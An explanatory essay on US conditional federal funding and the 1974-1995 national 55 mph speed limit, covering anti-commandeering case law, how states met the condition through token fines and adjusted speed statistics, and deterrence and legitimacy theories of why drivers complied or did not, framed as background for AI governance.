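# Conditional funding and rules people ignore: lessons from the 55 mph speed limit for AI governance

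## How spending conditions work and why people obey rules

Under conditional funding, a state, university or company must meet a requirement, called a spending condition, to receive or keep government money. The US Supreme Court has upheld many such conditions, including rules that open university campuses to military recruiters, put filtering software on library computers and press states to keep a drinking age of 21, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026). Since 2025, conditional funding has also been part of American disputes over artificial intelligence (AI).

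The national speed limit of 55 miles per hour lasted from 1974 to 1995. Congress tied the states' highway money to the limit, and every state adopted it, but most drivers on rural interstates, the long-distance highways outside the cities, went faster than 55. Why the states complied and most of these drivers did not depends on what the federal government can legally obtain with its money and on why people obey rules.

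### Why Congress pays for rules it may not order

The US Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, such as regulating commerce between the states, and leaves the rest to the states. Because the list does not include giving orders to state governments, the Supreme Court derived the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering a state legislature to pass a law or state officials to enforce a federal one.

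*New York v. United States* (1992) shows which kinds of pressure Congress may put on states. By 1979 only Nevada, Washington and South Carolina had working disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste. A 1985 act pushed the other states to make their own arrangements, and the abridged opinion in Oregon State University's *Constraints on Congressional Power* describes the three kinds of pressure it used. States that met a series of deadlines received payments from a fund. States that missed them faced double and then triple surcharges at the existing sites, and eventually exclusion. Any state that still had no outlet in 1996 had to take ownership of the waste and was liable for damage caused by its failure to do so. The Court upheld the payments and the restrictions on access but struck down the ownership clause. Congress could not force a state to own private waste or order it to regulate,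 so a choice between the two was "no choice at all".

*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to police. A 1993 gun law required local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready, and the Court held five to four that Congress could not compel them to do so. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) applied the rule to federal bans on new state laws. A federal statute had barred states from authorising sports betting, and its defenders argued that banning new state laws is different from ordering states to pass them, a distinction the Court called "empty". Within a year of the ruling, six states had legalised sports betting, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association (2018)*.

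Two of the justifications in *Murphy* matter for any federal rule that states carry out. The first is that voters know whom to blame when Congress regulates directly, but not when it orders a state to regulate. The second is that if Congress could make the states run its programmes, it would not have to weigh the benefits against the costs.

Congress can pay a state to adopt a policy that it could not impose, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Butler* (1936) that Congress may spend for the general welfare even on subjects outside its other powers. Bagenstos (2008) recounts in *Spending Clause Litigation* that when the Court tightened the limits on those other powers, legislators and scholars proposed turning the statutes it struck down into funding conditions. Courts require, among other things, that a condition be clear, relate to the money and not coerce the state. Vladeck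 (2026) explained to a Senate subcommittee in *Protecting American Citizenship II* that the bar on coercion follows from the anti-commandeering rule, because if a state cannot realistically refuse the money, Congress has in effect dictated the state's policy.

### Three routes to a national rule

Spending conditions compete with two other instruments, direct regulation and preemption, which is federal law overriding state law with no money involved.

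| Route | Who has to act | Can a state stay out? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | Firms and individuals | No | Federal agencies and courts |
| Preemption | Nobody in state government; the state's law gives way | No | Courts, which set the state law aside |
| Spending condition | The state, university or company that takes the money | Yes, by giving up the money | The recipient; the funder can withhold the money |

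Direct regulation is the simplest of the three. For example, federal law requires airlines to hold certificates, and federal officials enforce the requirement. This approach needs a power listed in the Constitution and federal staff. Enforcing a 55 mph limit this way would have required federal patrols on state roads, since under *Printz* Congress could not order state troopers to write the tickets.

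Preemption rests on the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme. Under *Murphy*, a preemptive law must use one of Congress's listed powers and must regulate private actors, not states. Such a law can remove state rules but cannot make a state write one, so by itself it does little for people who want more safety regulation. The largest attempt to use preemption on AI was a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate struck it 99 to 1. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that it would have removed state rules whether or not they conflicted with a federal one, and put no federal oversight in their place.

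Congress sometimes combines the routes. Its surface coal mining law let each state run its own programme to federal standards, and federal officials regulated the mines in states that declined. The Supreme Court accepts this arrangement because a refusal burdens the mine operators and the federal budget, and the state government loses nothing it was entitled to keep.

Spending conditions are practical because the recipient already has police, inspectors or compliance officers to enforce them, and its freedom to refuse keeps the bargain lawful. Governments can also attach conditions to money for private bodies. The Congressional Research Service finds that the requirements of clear notice and relatedness seem to apply to these conditions too, but some lower courts doubt that the ban on coercion does, because it exists to protect states. A government may therefore have more freedom to set conditions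 in a company's contract than in a state's grant.

### Two links, and either can break

A spending condition works in two steps. First, the recipient accepts the funder's offer by passing or signing up to the required rule (formal adoption). Then the recipient has to get the people under the rule, such as drivers, prison guards or laboratory staff, to follow it (actual compliance).

Among people who would not have behaved as required anyway, let *A* be the share whose state adopts the rule and *C* the share of those people who follow it. The share whose conduct conforms is then *A* × *C*. Every state adopted the speed limit, so *A* was 1 and more highway money could not have raised it, but on rural interstates *C* was below one half. Leverage, the money at stake as a share of the recipient's budget, puts pressure on the state but not on drivers, who lose nothing when their state loses a grant.

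*Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2026, shows the same break in a single incident. Louisiana's prison system takes federal money and in return accepts a statute that protects prisoners' religious practice. Damon Landor, a Rastafarian whose faith forbids him to cut his hair, handed officers at a new facility a court ruling that the statute generally bars prisons from cutting Rastafarians' hair. By his account, they threw it in the trash and shaved his head. He sued the officers for damages and lost, six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the spending power lets Congress make agreements but not regulate conduct, and that an agreement binds only those who knowingly accept it. It held that the officers had not agreed to anything, since drawing a salary from a funded employer did not count as consent.

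McConnell, in *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor*, sees implications well beyond prisons. By the same logic, a university that accepts a safety condition on a grant is responsible for meeting it, but a researcher there who never signed anything is not, unless some other law applies. Congress could ask recipients to obtain separate agreements from their staff, an option the Court raised. Otherwise, the funder's main remedy is to cut off the recipient's money, and any penalty for the individual has to come from the recipient.

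A legislature that wants the money but not the rule can pass the required statute with a trivial fine, or assign nobody to enforce it. This is token compliance, in which the recipient meets the letter of the condition but weakens its effect.

### Obedience as a calculation

Why *C* is high for some rules and low for others is a question about the people at the end of the chain. One answer comes from economics. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. If *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* the penalty in money terms and *Y* the gain from the offence, the expected utility of offending is

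*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*),

where *U* converts money into satisfaction. For somebody indifferent to risk this reduces to a simple comparison between the gain and the expected penalty, *p* × *f*. Suppose that police ticket one speeding trip in 200 and the fine is $150. The expected penalty is 75 cents a trip, and a driver who values the time saved at a dollar will speed. Compliance that comes from this comparison is deterrence.

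Doubling either the fine or the chance of a ticket raises the expected penalty to $1.50. In Becker's model, the chance of being caught matters more than the size of the penalty only to people who like risk, and the size matters more to people who dislike it. Judges and police have long held that the chance matters more, and Becker cited two studies of seven serious crimes across the American states in which it usually did. However, felonies of the 1960s differ considerably from speeding or paperwork offences.

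Traffic cameras make it nearly certain that speeding drivers will be caught at one spot, without changing the rule. After Chicago installed its first 51 speed cameras in 2013, the number of speeding cars they recorded fell by 43 percent on average, according to Streetsblog Chicago's *New data shows Chicago's speed cameras are effective in preventing traffic deaths* (2021). This drop did not require the limit to become more legitimate. The figure covers only the places where cameras stood, and drivers may have sped up again further on.

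Under a spending condition, the recipient usually sets both the probability of being punished (*p*) and the fine (*f*). If either is close to zero, so is the expected fine (*p* × *f*). A token fine or minimal policing is therefore enough to make an adopted rule ineffective.

### Obedience as a duty

The rival explanation is that most people follow most laws because they think they should. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (*Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, 2009) define legitimacy as popular acceptance of officials' right to govern, and expect it to make compliance more likely. Applied to a single rule, legitimacy means that the people subject to the rule believe its maker has the right to make it and that they ought to obey it.

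The main evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which Hamilton (1991) reviewed in *Understanding Legal Compliance*. Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 randomly selected Chicago residents by telephone in the spring of 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about their compliance, their views of the authorities and their personal dealings with police and courts. Decisions to comply depended mostly on personal morality and on whether people saw the legal demand as legitimate. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures, and their judgments of fairness depended less on winning or losing than on factors such as having a chance to state their case.

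The second round of interviews let Tyler follow how an encounter with the police changed a person's views, which a single survey cannot do. Hamilton admired this but also saw it as the study's weak point. Only 291 people in the second round had dealt with the police or courts when they had something at stake, and other statistical models might also fit the data from the repeat interviews. Hamilton judged these the results most in need of replication, and wondered whether the theory holds outside stable and prosperous democracies. Another limit is that Tyler measured compliance by asking people about it, and those who respect the law may be less willing to admit breaking it.

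The two accounts are less opposed than they look. Besides the probability and size of the penalty, Becker's equation for the number of offences has a catch-all term that includes a person's willingness to break the law. Tyler in effect studied that term and found that it covers a good deal. They disagree about whether a government should put its effort into patrols or into winning consent.

Morality does less to make people obey a rule when they see nothing wrong with breaking it. Tyler, in *Obeying the Law in America*, observes that parts of the public feel this way about illegal parking, copying software and some drug use. Failing to file an audit or log a safety test probably belongs in the same group. Compliance with such rules has to depend mostly on legitimacy and deterrence, and a spending condition may weaken legitimacy. When a legislature adopts a rule to keep its grant, people can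 see that it was not persuaded of the rule's merits, and they may have had no say at any stage. Tyler's theory would predict resentment in that case, but the Chicago study did not test it.

### Other reasons for breaking a rule

Low compliance does not prove that people reject a rule or its maker. At least four other causes produce the same numbers.

Ignorance is the simplest reason for breaking a rule, and it can affect funding recipients as well as individuals. *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) concerned a grant programme for people with developmental disabilities. The statute's opening findings referred to a right to treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Supreme Court held that this was a general statement of policy and that states taking the money had no clear notice of a duty to provide such treatment. States that failed to provide it were therefore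 not defying Congress.

Vagueness differs from ignorance in that people know the rule exists but cannot tell what it requires. The pandemic relief act of 2021 forbade states from using its money to "directly or indirectly offset" a loss of tax revenue, but it did not define an indirect offset or give a baseline for measuring the loss. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the condition between 2022 and 2024. Individuals and firms tend to interpret a vague rule in the way that suits them, and an outside observer may count this as defiance.

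People who fully accept a rule may still break it because complying costs too much. A small company may agree that a regulator has the right to require a test but skip it because the test costs more than the product earns. A higher penalty or a cheaper test might change its decision, but a fairer procedure probably would not.

The last cause is the belief that nobody else complies. Levi and colleagues describe paying taxes as quasi-voluntary because people choose to pay, though the state is ready to punish those who do not. People find it easier to keep complying when others seem to be complying too. A driver who holds to 55 while every other car passes at 65 sees that others ignore the limit, and if that driver speeds up, the next one sees one more car ignoring it. For this reason alone, traffic on two roads could settle at very different speeds even if the limit, the fine and drivers' opinion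 of Congress were the same.

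## The 55 mph speed limit: how highway money moved the states

Congress succeeded in using highway money to get states to adopt the 55 mph limit. Every state had the limit in force by March 1974, about two months after the law passed, and when Nevada posted a higher one in 1986, it stayed in force for about a minute. Congress ran into trouble when it tried to use highway money to slow drivers as well.

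### An emergency measure that became permanent

In the autumn of 1973 the Arab members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, stopped selling oil to the United States. On November 26 President Richard Nixon proposed a national limit of 50 mph for cars and 55 mph for trucks and buses, saying that each used fuel efficiently at those speeds. California's truckers objected that two limits on the same road would be unsafe. Congress settled on 55 mph for all vehicles, and Nixon signed the *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974) on January 2.

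The act made highway funding conditional instead of giving orders to drivers or states. Starting on the sixtieth day after signing, the Secretary of Transportation could not approve any federally aided highway project in a state that allowed more than 55 mph on any public highway. Divided highways of four or more lanes that had allowed 55 or more in November 1973 needed a limit of exactly 55, so some states that had dropped to 50 during the crisis had to raise their limits again. To make compliance easier, Congress let federal money cover the whole cost of new signs and let governors comply by administrative order where state law allowed it. The condition was due to expire on June 30, 1975, or earlier if the president declared the shortage over.

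A state that refused to adopt the 55 mph limit would lose approval for every new federally aided road project, not a fixed percentage of its grant. Nevada later said it stood to lose about 95 percent of its highway funds, according to *Nevada v. Skinner* (1989), a federal appeals ruling on the limit from the Ninth Circuit.

On the day Nixon signed the act, 12 states already had a maximum of 55 and nine had gone down to 50. The other 29 (a figure also given in Streetsblog USA's *50 Years Since Nixon's 'National Speed Limit'*) had to lower their limits, and did so within the sixty days or close to it. The money was not the only cause, because the fuel shortage was also pushing states to lower their limits. In his *Statement on Signing the Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act*, Nixon thanked the many states that had done so voluntarily, before any funds were at risk.

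In December, the Texas highway commission voted 3–0 to adopt a 55 mph limit, but within days the state's attorney general ruled that only the legislature could set a statewide limit.

Several states tied their 55 mph limits to the federal law. California passed an emergency law that took effect a day before Nixon signed the federal one and had the same 1975 expiration date, according to *People v. Williams* (1985), a California appeal over a speeding ticket. When Congress made its limit permanent, California extended its own and eventually provided that it would lapse 120 days after a federal repeal. Kansas suspended its old limits of 70 mph by day and 60 by night, to be restored when Congress lifted its restrictions. Montana went further and told its attorney general to proclaim whatever limit federal funding required. The Montana Supreme Court struck that law down in 1981 because it handed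 the legislature's power to Congress, but said a 55 mph limit passed by the legislature itself would have been valid.

President Gerald Ford signed the permanent limit into law on January 4, 1975. Road deaths had fallen sharply in 1974, so the limit's supporters, including the House committee behind the bill, defended it on safety grounds as well as for saving fuel. The new law also required each state to certify every year that it was enforcing the limit.

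### From posting signs to slowing traffic

The certificate was a weak tool. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 1977 that states objected to federal involvement in traffic enforcement, which they considered a state matter. GAO also noted that the Secretary had to withhold approval of all federally aided construction if a state failed to set the limit. The federal government had no comparable leverage over a state that set the limit but did little to enforce it.

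Congress responded in the Highway Safety Act of 1978 by making the states answerable for how fast people drove. The procedure, as it appears in the U.S. Code's *National maximum speed limit* (1994) and in the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a study that Congress had requested, ran as follows:

1. The state measured speeds at a sample of sites on its 55 mph roads and weighted the results by the traffic each type of road carried.
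2. It adjusted the figures for inaccurate speedometers and sampling error, then reported them to the Federal Highway Administration, the agency that distributes highway money.
3. If too many drivers exceeded 55, the Secretary had to reduce the state's highway money for a later year.
4. If the cut would cause hardship, the Secretary postponed it for a year.
5. Once speeding fell to the permitted level, the Secretary had to release the withheld money.

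The 1978 schedule grew stricter each year. A state could pass in 1979 with 70 percent of its traffic above 55 mph, but the allowance shrank by ten percentage points a year and was due to reach 30 percent in 1983. A state that failed could lose up to 5 percent of the affected funds in each of the first three years and up to 10 percent in each of the last two.

In 1981, when it was clear that the states could not keep up, Congress froze the compliance standard at 50 percent and never enforced the higher standards set for 1982 and 1983. It capped the cut in highway funds at 5 percent for fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and 10 percent after that. It also repealed the incentive grants in the 1978 law, leaving only the penalty.

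A state whose drivers ignored the limit could lose up to 10 percent of its federal funds for primary, secondary and urban roads, but none of its interstate money. The Transportation Research Board put the full cut at 3 to 4 percent of a state's total highway aid. By contrast, a state that refused to adopt the limit risked nearly all its federal road money.

The cut also took money from state transportation departments, even though state and local police wrote the tickets and judges set the fines. A governor could put pressure on the state police but had much less influence over a county sheriff or a traffic court. Federal grants to help police enforce the limit came to $17 million in fiscal 1982, about 4 percent of what enforcement cost the states.

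### How states passed the speed test

In 1980, 23 states failed the 50 percent test on their raw numbers, with more than half of their recorded traffic above 55 mph. By 1983, 37 states failed it. All 37 then adjusted their 1983 figures until they complied.

The most popular adjustment came from California. If *A* is the percentage of vehicles above 55 mph and *B* the percentage above 60, the adjusted figure is

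*D* = 0.5 × (*A* − *B*) + *B*.

The formula leaves half of the drivers traveling between 55 and 60 mph out of the count of speeders. In California's 1980 figures, 61.7 percent of drivers exceeded 55 mph and 27.4 percent exceeded 60 mph, so the state's official speeding rate was about 44.5 percent. The formula lowered the average state's rate by about 14 percentage points.

The argument for the adjustment was that some speedometers read low, so some drivers broke the limit without knowing it. The Transportation Research Board's committee pointed out that, on the government's own assumptions, just as many speedometers read high, so an equal number of drivers believed they were speeding when they were not. If the purpose was to count people who meant to break the law, the two groups cancelled out and no adjustment was needed.

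The allowance for sampling error was sounder but rewarded poor measurement. A state could subtract the largest error its sample was likely to contain, which was larger for smaller samples. Virginia, with about 36 monitoring stations, subtracted 7.7 points, while Texas, with about 100, subtracted 3.12. Other states adjusted the weights. Nevada argued in 1982 that the Census Bureau had enlarged the state's urban areas, and it reclassified some fast rural highways as urban. This lowered its rate from 51.2 percent to exactly 50.0, just enough to comply.

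Federal officials had some reason to be generous, because Congress had told them to allow for speedometer error and did not want to punish a state for an inaccurate measurement. But the committee concluded that the agency was relying on "liberal adjustments of dubious statistical merit" to avoid withholding money.

In February 1983 Craig Fuller, an aide to President Ronald Reagan, was following up Reagan's request to relieve the states of the limit. Repeal looked close to impossible, so Fuller asked whether the Secretary could impose a token penalty on states that did not enforce the limit, since the law set a maximum cut but no minimum. John Roberts, then a White House lawyer and later Chief Justice, advised against it in *National Maximum Speed Limit* (1983). He agreed that the law set no minimum, but argued that Congress had added the penalty because it expected states to adopt the limit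 and then ignore it. The White House counsel sent Fuller a memo to the same effect.

### Whether any state lost money

In 1985 the Department of Transportation found that Arizona, Maryland and Vermont had failed the test for fiscal 1984 even after adjustments. Maryland's police issued about 170 speeding tickets that year for every mile of 55 mph road, against a national average of 14, according to GAO's *Highway Safety* (1988). The department still set aside 10 percent of the affected funds, more than $5.5 million, until the state complied, and cited Maryland again the same year.

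Maryland's officials blamed the state's noncompliance on the roads in the sample. The state kept its undivided two-lane roads at 50 mph for safety, so its 55 mph roads were mostly fast, modern highways. The officials believed that raising the limit on the two-lane roads to 55 would probably have brought the state into compliance, because slow traffic on them would have lowered the average speed. A California study reported that another state had done this. Maryland instead drew a new sample in 1986, with federal approval, moving ten monitoring sites to places that reflected hills and congestion, and then passed.

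Maine also escaped by drawing a new sample. Vermont instead issued more tickets with higher fines, put its governor in a media campaign, and returned to compliance. In both states, federal officials had at some point caught police parking patrol cars beside the monitoring equipment while it was running, and threw out the readings. GAO inspectors visited one New York site with a 55 mph sign behind a tree, in a residential area where the speed limits were 30 mph or lower.

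GAO counted 12 states that had faced sanctions between 1978 and 1988. Maryland became entitled to the funds the department had set aside when it returned to compliance. Congress blocked the penalties for later offenders through spending laws in 1990 and 1991. The law passed in October 1991 also ordered the Secretary to restore any money reduced or reserved because of speeding in fiscal 1990. That December, a wider highway law exempted every state from withholding for fiscal years 1990 and 1991. Some states had money held back for a time, but the U.S. Code notes and the reviews by GAO and the Transportation Research Board record no permanent loss.

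### Five-dollar fines

States that disliked the 55 mph limit could resist it more safely by setting low fines than by posting a higher limit, because the 1974 and 1975 laws required the limit but set no minimum fine for breaking it. In 1981, 33 state legislatures debated measures against the limit, and several laws that states passed in those years are clear cases of token compliance.

| State | What changed |
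|---|---|
| Nevada | From 1981, a $5 "energy wasting" fee for speeds up to 70 mph, about $15 with court costs; the old maximum fine was $500 |
| Arizona | A $15 fine for 56 to 65 mph; the old maximum was $100 |
| Idaho and Montana | "Energy wasting" fines in the same $5 to $15 range for speeds up to the pre-1974 limit |
| North Dakota | Fine at 65 mph cut from $20 to $10 and licence points from two to one; by 1986, no points up to 15 mph over the limit |
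| South Dakota | Lower fines in 1985; from 1986, no points up to 10 mph over the limit |
| Minnesota | From August 1986, tickets for 65 mph or less no longer counted toward losing a licence |
| Oklahoma | Same fine, but the violation stayed off the driver's record |

Insurers use licence points to set premiums, and the Transportation Research Board judged that higher premiums were probably the largest cost of a speeding conviction. Oklahoma could therefore remove most of the penalty by not assigning points, even if it left the fine unchanged. At one ticket for every 200 trips, cutting a $150 fine to $15 lowers the expected penalty from 75 cents a trip to 7.5 cents.

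Low fines did not always mean lax enforcement. Nevada's troopers had orders to keep writing tickets after the fee took effect. The Transportation Research Board compared seven states that had low fines and no points with 26 states that had higher fines and points. The low-penalty states issued about twice as many citations per mile driven. Overall, 58.5 percent of their traffic exceeded 55 mph in 1983, compared with 51.9 percent in the other group, but on rural interstates the figure was 73 percent in both groups. The board's committee found no identifiable relationship between the penalties in state law and compliance. It suspected that local opinion shaped both the laws and how people drove.

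This makes the small fines better evidence of what legislators thought of the rule than of why drivers broke it. They also show a gap in the funding condition, because a state that fined drivers $15 for going 65 kept all its highway money as long as it posted the right signs and its adjusted share of drivers exceeding 55 was no more than 50 percent.

### Nevada posts 70

In June 1985, Nevada's legislature defied the national limit with a law that let the state transportation department post limits of 70 mph. But the law required the limit to drop back to 55 mph as soon as federal officials threatened the state's highway aid.

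The law took effect on July 1, 1986, and at 7:30 that morning state officials set a 70 mph limit on 33 miles of Interstate 80 west of Lovelock. (Some later accounts give three miles and June 1; the distance and date here come from the court's opinion.) About a minute later, the head of the Federal Highway Administration's Nevada office notified the state that it would lose all future highway funds unless it lowered the limit. The 70 mph limit immediately expired under its own terms, so Nevada had risked almost nothing to get a federal threat it could challenge in court.

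Nevada argued that the threat to 95 percent of its highway money left it no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court's drinking-age case, only 5 percent of certain highway funds had been at stake. Nevada lost in the trial court and again in 1989, when a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel upheld the national limit. The decision bound nine western states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs U.S. on the 55-M.P.H. Limit*. Those nine included all four states with "energy wasting" fines.

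The judges called the coercion limit "highly suspect" as a way to settle such disputes, because nobody could say how to measure it. They asked whether a court should look at the share of the highway programme at risk, the share of the federal grant or the share of the state's whole income. They also wondered whether it mattered that Nevada had chosen not to have an income tax, and whether losing grants could ever coerce a state that can always raise taxes. They noted that no federal court had yet used the limit to strike down a condition.

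The judges did not have to answer these questions, because they found that Congress could have imposed a national speed limit directly under its power to regulate interstate commerce. They reasoned that Congress could therefore also take the milder step of withholding money from states that declined the limit, so it did not matter whether doing so was coercive.

This is why some summaries misleadingly describe the speed limit as a use of the commerce power. The 1974 act worked only through approval of federally funded projects, and both sides argued the case as one about the spending power. The court accepted that framing and used the commerce power to explain why the spending condition was valid, though in a footnote it doubted that the highway statute rested on a single power. Four years earlier, the court in *People v. Williams* had upheld the limit purely as a spending condition. It rejected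 a driver's claim that Congress had coerced California, and found that the condition was clear and that slower traffic served the same safety goals as the highway programme.

The judges in the Nevada case rejected the state's complaint that the federal government was commandeering its police, reasoning that Nevada could defend itself through its representatives in Congress. They also assumed that Congress could directly order a state to comply with a 55 mph standard. Three years later, the Supreme Court undermined that assumption in *New York v. United States*, ruling that Congress could not give direct orders to state legislatures. The Nevada ruling's narrower point, that Congress could itself regulate traffic on interstate highways, does not depend on the assumption.

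### Why Congress gave way

Congress had already changed the limit by the time the Ninth Circuit ruled. In September 1986 the Senate voted for an amendment by Steve Symms of Idaho to allow 65 mph on rural interstates. Reagan supported it, but the highway bill containing it failed in negotiations with the House. The next highway bill passed, and from April 2, 1987 states could post 65 mph on interstates outside urban areas of 50,000 people or more. That December Congress created a trial programme that let the first 20 states to apply do the same on similar rural highways.

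The original reason for the limit had weakened as fear of oil shortages faded. The safety case was also weakest on rural interstates, which carried 19 percent of the traffic on 55 mph roads but had only 9 percent of the deaths, even though their drivers were the fastest. Highway safety groups, including the National Safety Council and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, still fought the change, as did the national truckers' association. The California Highway Patrol welcomed it.

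The speed test added to the pressure for a higher limit. GAO found that recorded speeds had risen again despite the adjustments, so more and more states faced a funding cut. If Washington had applied the 50 percent rule to the unadjusted 1983 figures, it would have had to penalise 37 states, which elected 74 of the 100 senators. Raising the limit on rural interstates removed the problem because driving at 60 on those roads became legal and the roads, the fastest in each state, dropped out of the sample. By March 1988, 39 states had raised the limit. The Transportation Research Board later described the 65 mph limit, and then repeal, as Congress's response to declining compliance.

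A better test might have preserved the condition. In 1984 the Transportation Research Board proposed scoring each state by how fast its speeders went. Each percent of drivers would add one point at 55 to 59 mph, five points at 60 to 64, and ten points at 65 or more, and a state would fail if it scored above, say, 300. A state where everybody drove 57 would pass with 100 points despite failing the existing test, while a state where a third of drivers went 65 and the rest obeyed would fail with about 330 despite passing the existing one. GAO recommended in 1988 that the department study such weights. The department agreed that the test was flawed but expected states to find new ways around any new formula, and wanted to go back to relying on a governor's signature. GAO eventually closed its recommendation as not implemented.

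Congress sided with the auditors in December 1991. It scheduled the 50 percent rule to end two years later and ordered the department to write a new one that gave more weight to the worst speeding and took account of the type of road. States that failed to meet it would have some of their highway money transferred to other uses, a milder penalty than losing it. The department issued the rule but took no action against any state under it.

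In June 1995 a Senate committee proposed a highway bill that ended the national limit, arguing that states were better placed to set their own. Harry Reid of Nevada agreed for cars but wanted to keep a national limit for large trucks, according to the debate archived on ibiblio. President Bill Clinton signed the repeal on November 28, 1995, as part of the National Highway System Designation Act. The repeal took effect on December 8, which some accounts give as the signing date. Norman Mineta, a California congressman who opposed repeal, had warned the House that at least five states already had laws that would raise their limits immediately, with Oklahoma's going to 70.

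## The 55 mph speed limit: why drivers ignored it and what it achieved

By the mid-1980s, more than four in five drivers on some states' rural interstates were exceeding 55 mph. Their average speed was still several miles per hour lower than in 1973, and the limit probably accounts for some of the drop. The share of drivers who broke the limit is therefore a poor measure of what it achieved.

### How many drivers broke the limit

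The highest violation rates came from interstates, especially rural ones.

| Place | Date | Roads | Drivers above 55 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | April–June 1982 | Interstates | 83% |
| United States | 1982 | Rural interstates | 70% |
| United States | 1982 | Urban interstates | Just over 50% |
| Texas | 1985 | Rural interstates | 82.2% |
| Texas | 1985 | Urban interstates | 67.2% |
| Texas | 1985 | All roads | 61.6% |
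| Connecticut | October–December 1988 | Rural interstates | 85% |

The national figures come from the Highway Users Federation, an industry group, as reported in *55 m.p.h. -- enforce it or change it*, a 1982 Christian Science Monitor editorial. The Texas survey is the most useful of these sources because one agency measured speeds at 101 places on six types of road in the same year. The New York and Connecticut figures cover only interstates, so they don't measure how people drove on ordinary roads.

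A violation rate also counts a driver at 56 mph the same as one at 90. The National Academies' *Managing Speeds*, a chapter of a 1998 study by the Transportation Research Board, gives more detailed figures for 18 states that later raised their limits. On their rural interstates in late 1986, the average speed was 60.6 mph, and 85 percent of drivers went no faster than 66.6 mph. If speeds followed a bell curve, about 82 percent of these drivers exceeded 55 mph, but fewer than a quarter exceeded 65 and about 6 percent exceeded 70, so most violators were within 10 mph of the limit.

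### Why engineers would have chosen a higher number

To set a speed limit, traffic engineers usually start by measuring how fast drivers choose to go when the road ahead is clear, in daylight and good weather. They find the speed that 85 percent of drivers do not exceed, called the 85th percentile. They then adjust it for the crash record and for hazards drivers cannot easily see, such as hidden driveways, and post a limit close to the result. Only the fastest 15 percent or so then break the law. Police usually ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit, so they can concentrate on a small number of very fast drivers.

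This convention assumes that most people can judge a safe speed. Crash studies from the 1960s and 1970 gave it some support, finding that on certain roads the drivers least likely to crash were those between the average speed and roughly the 85th percentile. The National Academies doubted that this held on every type of road, especially city streets with pedestrians. The 85th percentile also tends to rise when limits rise. *Setting Speed Limits*, guidance from the Institute of Transportation Engineers, now treats the 85th percentile as a description of how people drive, which cannot by itself establish the appropriate speed.

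By this convention, 55 was far too low for rural interstates. The average speed on them in 1973 was 65.0 mph, and speeds typically varied by about 7 mph from the average, which puts the 85th percentile near 72. Fewer than one driver in ten would have been at or below 55. In 1986 Jerry Baum, director of the South Dakota Highway Patrol, asked why he had to post a trooper on an interstate at ten in the morning to catch someone driving 60 on a system designed for 70. He said the trooper could be looking for drunk drivers on a Friday night instead.

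The average speed on rural interstates fell to 57.6 mph in 1974. Since speeds usually spread fairly evenly around the average, more than half of drivers there probably exceeded 55 mph even in the limit's best year. On smaller, "secondary" rural roads, the average had been 52.6 mph before the limit, so many drivers could comply without slowing down.

The violation rate depended partly on where Congress set the limit. A Federal Highway Administration study of roads where officials had changed the posted limit found that violations rose when the limit went down and fell when it went up, although speeds barely changed. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the 18 states that raised the limit to 65. Their average speed rose to 64.0 mph by 1990, but the share of drivers breaking the limit fell from about 82 percent to about 44 percent, assuming speeds followed a bell curve.

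An unrealistic limit cannot explain all of the speeding, though. On a group of Houston freeways, 15 percent of drivers exceeded 70 mph just before the limit rose to 70 in the mid-1990s, and 50 percent did a year later. The National Academies suggested that some drivers expected police to allow the same margin above the new limit as above the old one.

### What a ticket cost

In 1982 a first speeding conviction in New York could bring a $100 fine or 30 days in jail. A third within 18 months could bring a $500 fine, up to 180 days in jail and the loss of a licence for six months. Yet 83 percent of drivers on the state's interstates exceeded the limit that spring.

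A worked example shows why this need not be surprising. Suppose a driver covers 100 miles of interstate at 65 mph instead of 55. The trip takes 92 minutes instead of 109, saving about 17 minutes. Suppose also that police ticket one such trip in 500. This is an assumption, but a plausible one, since a person who made ten of these trips a month would get a ticket about once every four years. In Becker's terms, the expected fine is

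$100 × 1/500 = 20 cents.

If the driver values time at $6 an hour, which was below the average wage, the 17 minutes are worth about $1.68, eight times the expected fine. Even someone who makes ten such trips a month has less than a one in 150 chance of three convictions within 18 months.

Speeding probably cost drivers more in fuel than in expected fines. Segal (1987), in *Speed Limits for Motor Vehicles*, a Congressional Research Service brief, described an example used by opponents of the limit. Driving 550 miles at 55 instead of 70 saved $5 in gasoline but took two hours longer, so it was worthwhile only for people who valued their time at less than $2.50 an hour. At the same rate, driving 100 miles at 65 instead of 55 uses roughly 60 cents of extra gasoline. Adding the expected fine brings the cost of speeding to 80 cents, less than half the value of the time saved.

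To make this driver slow down, the expected fine would have to rise to $1.08. At $100 a ticket, police would have to ticket the driver on about one trip in 93, more than five times the assumed rate. If a conviction also added $300 to the driver's insurance premiums, the total expected cost at the assumed rate would be $1.40, which is still too low to slow this driver. It would slow only people who valued their time at less than $5 an hour.

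The example also helps explain why the Transportation Research Board's committee found no clear link between a state's penalties and its drivers' compliance. If a driver gets one ticket every 500 trips, raising the fine from $15 to $100 adds only 17 cents to the expected cost of a trip, about a tenth of what the time saved is worth.

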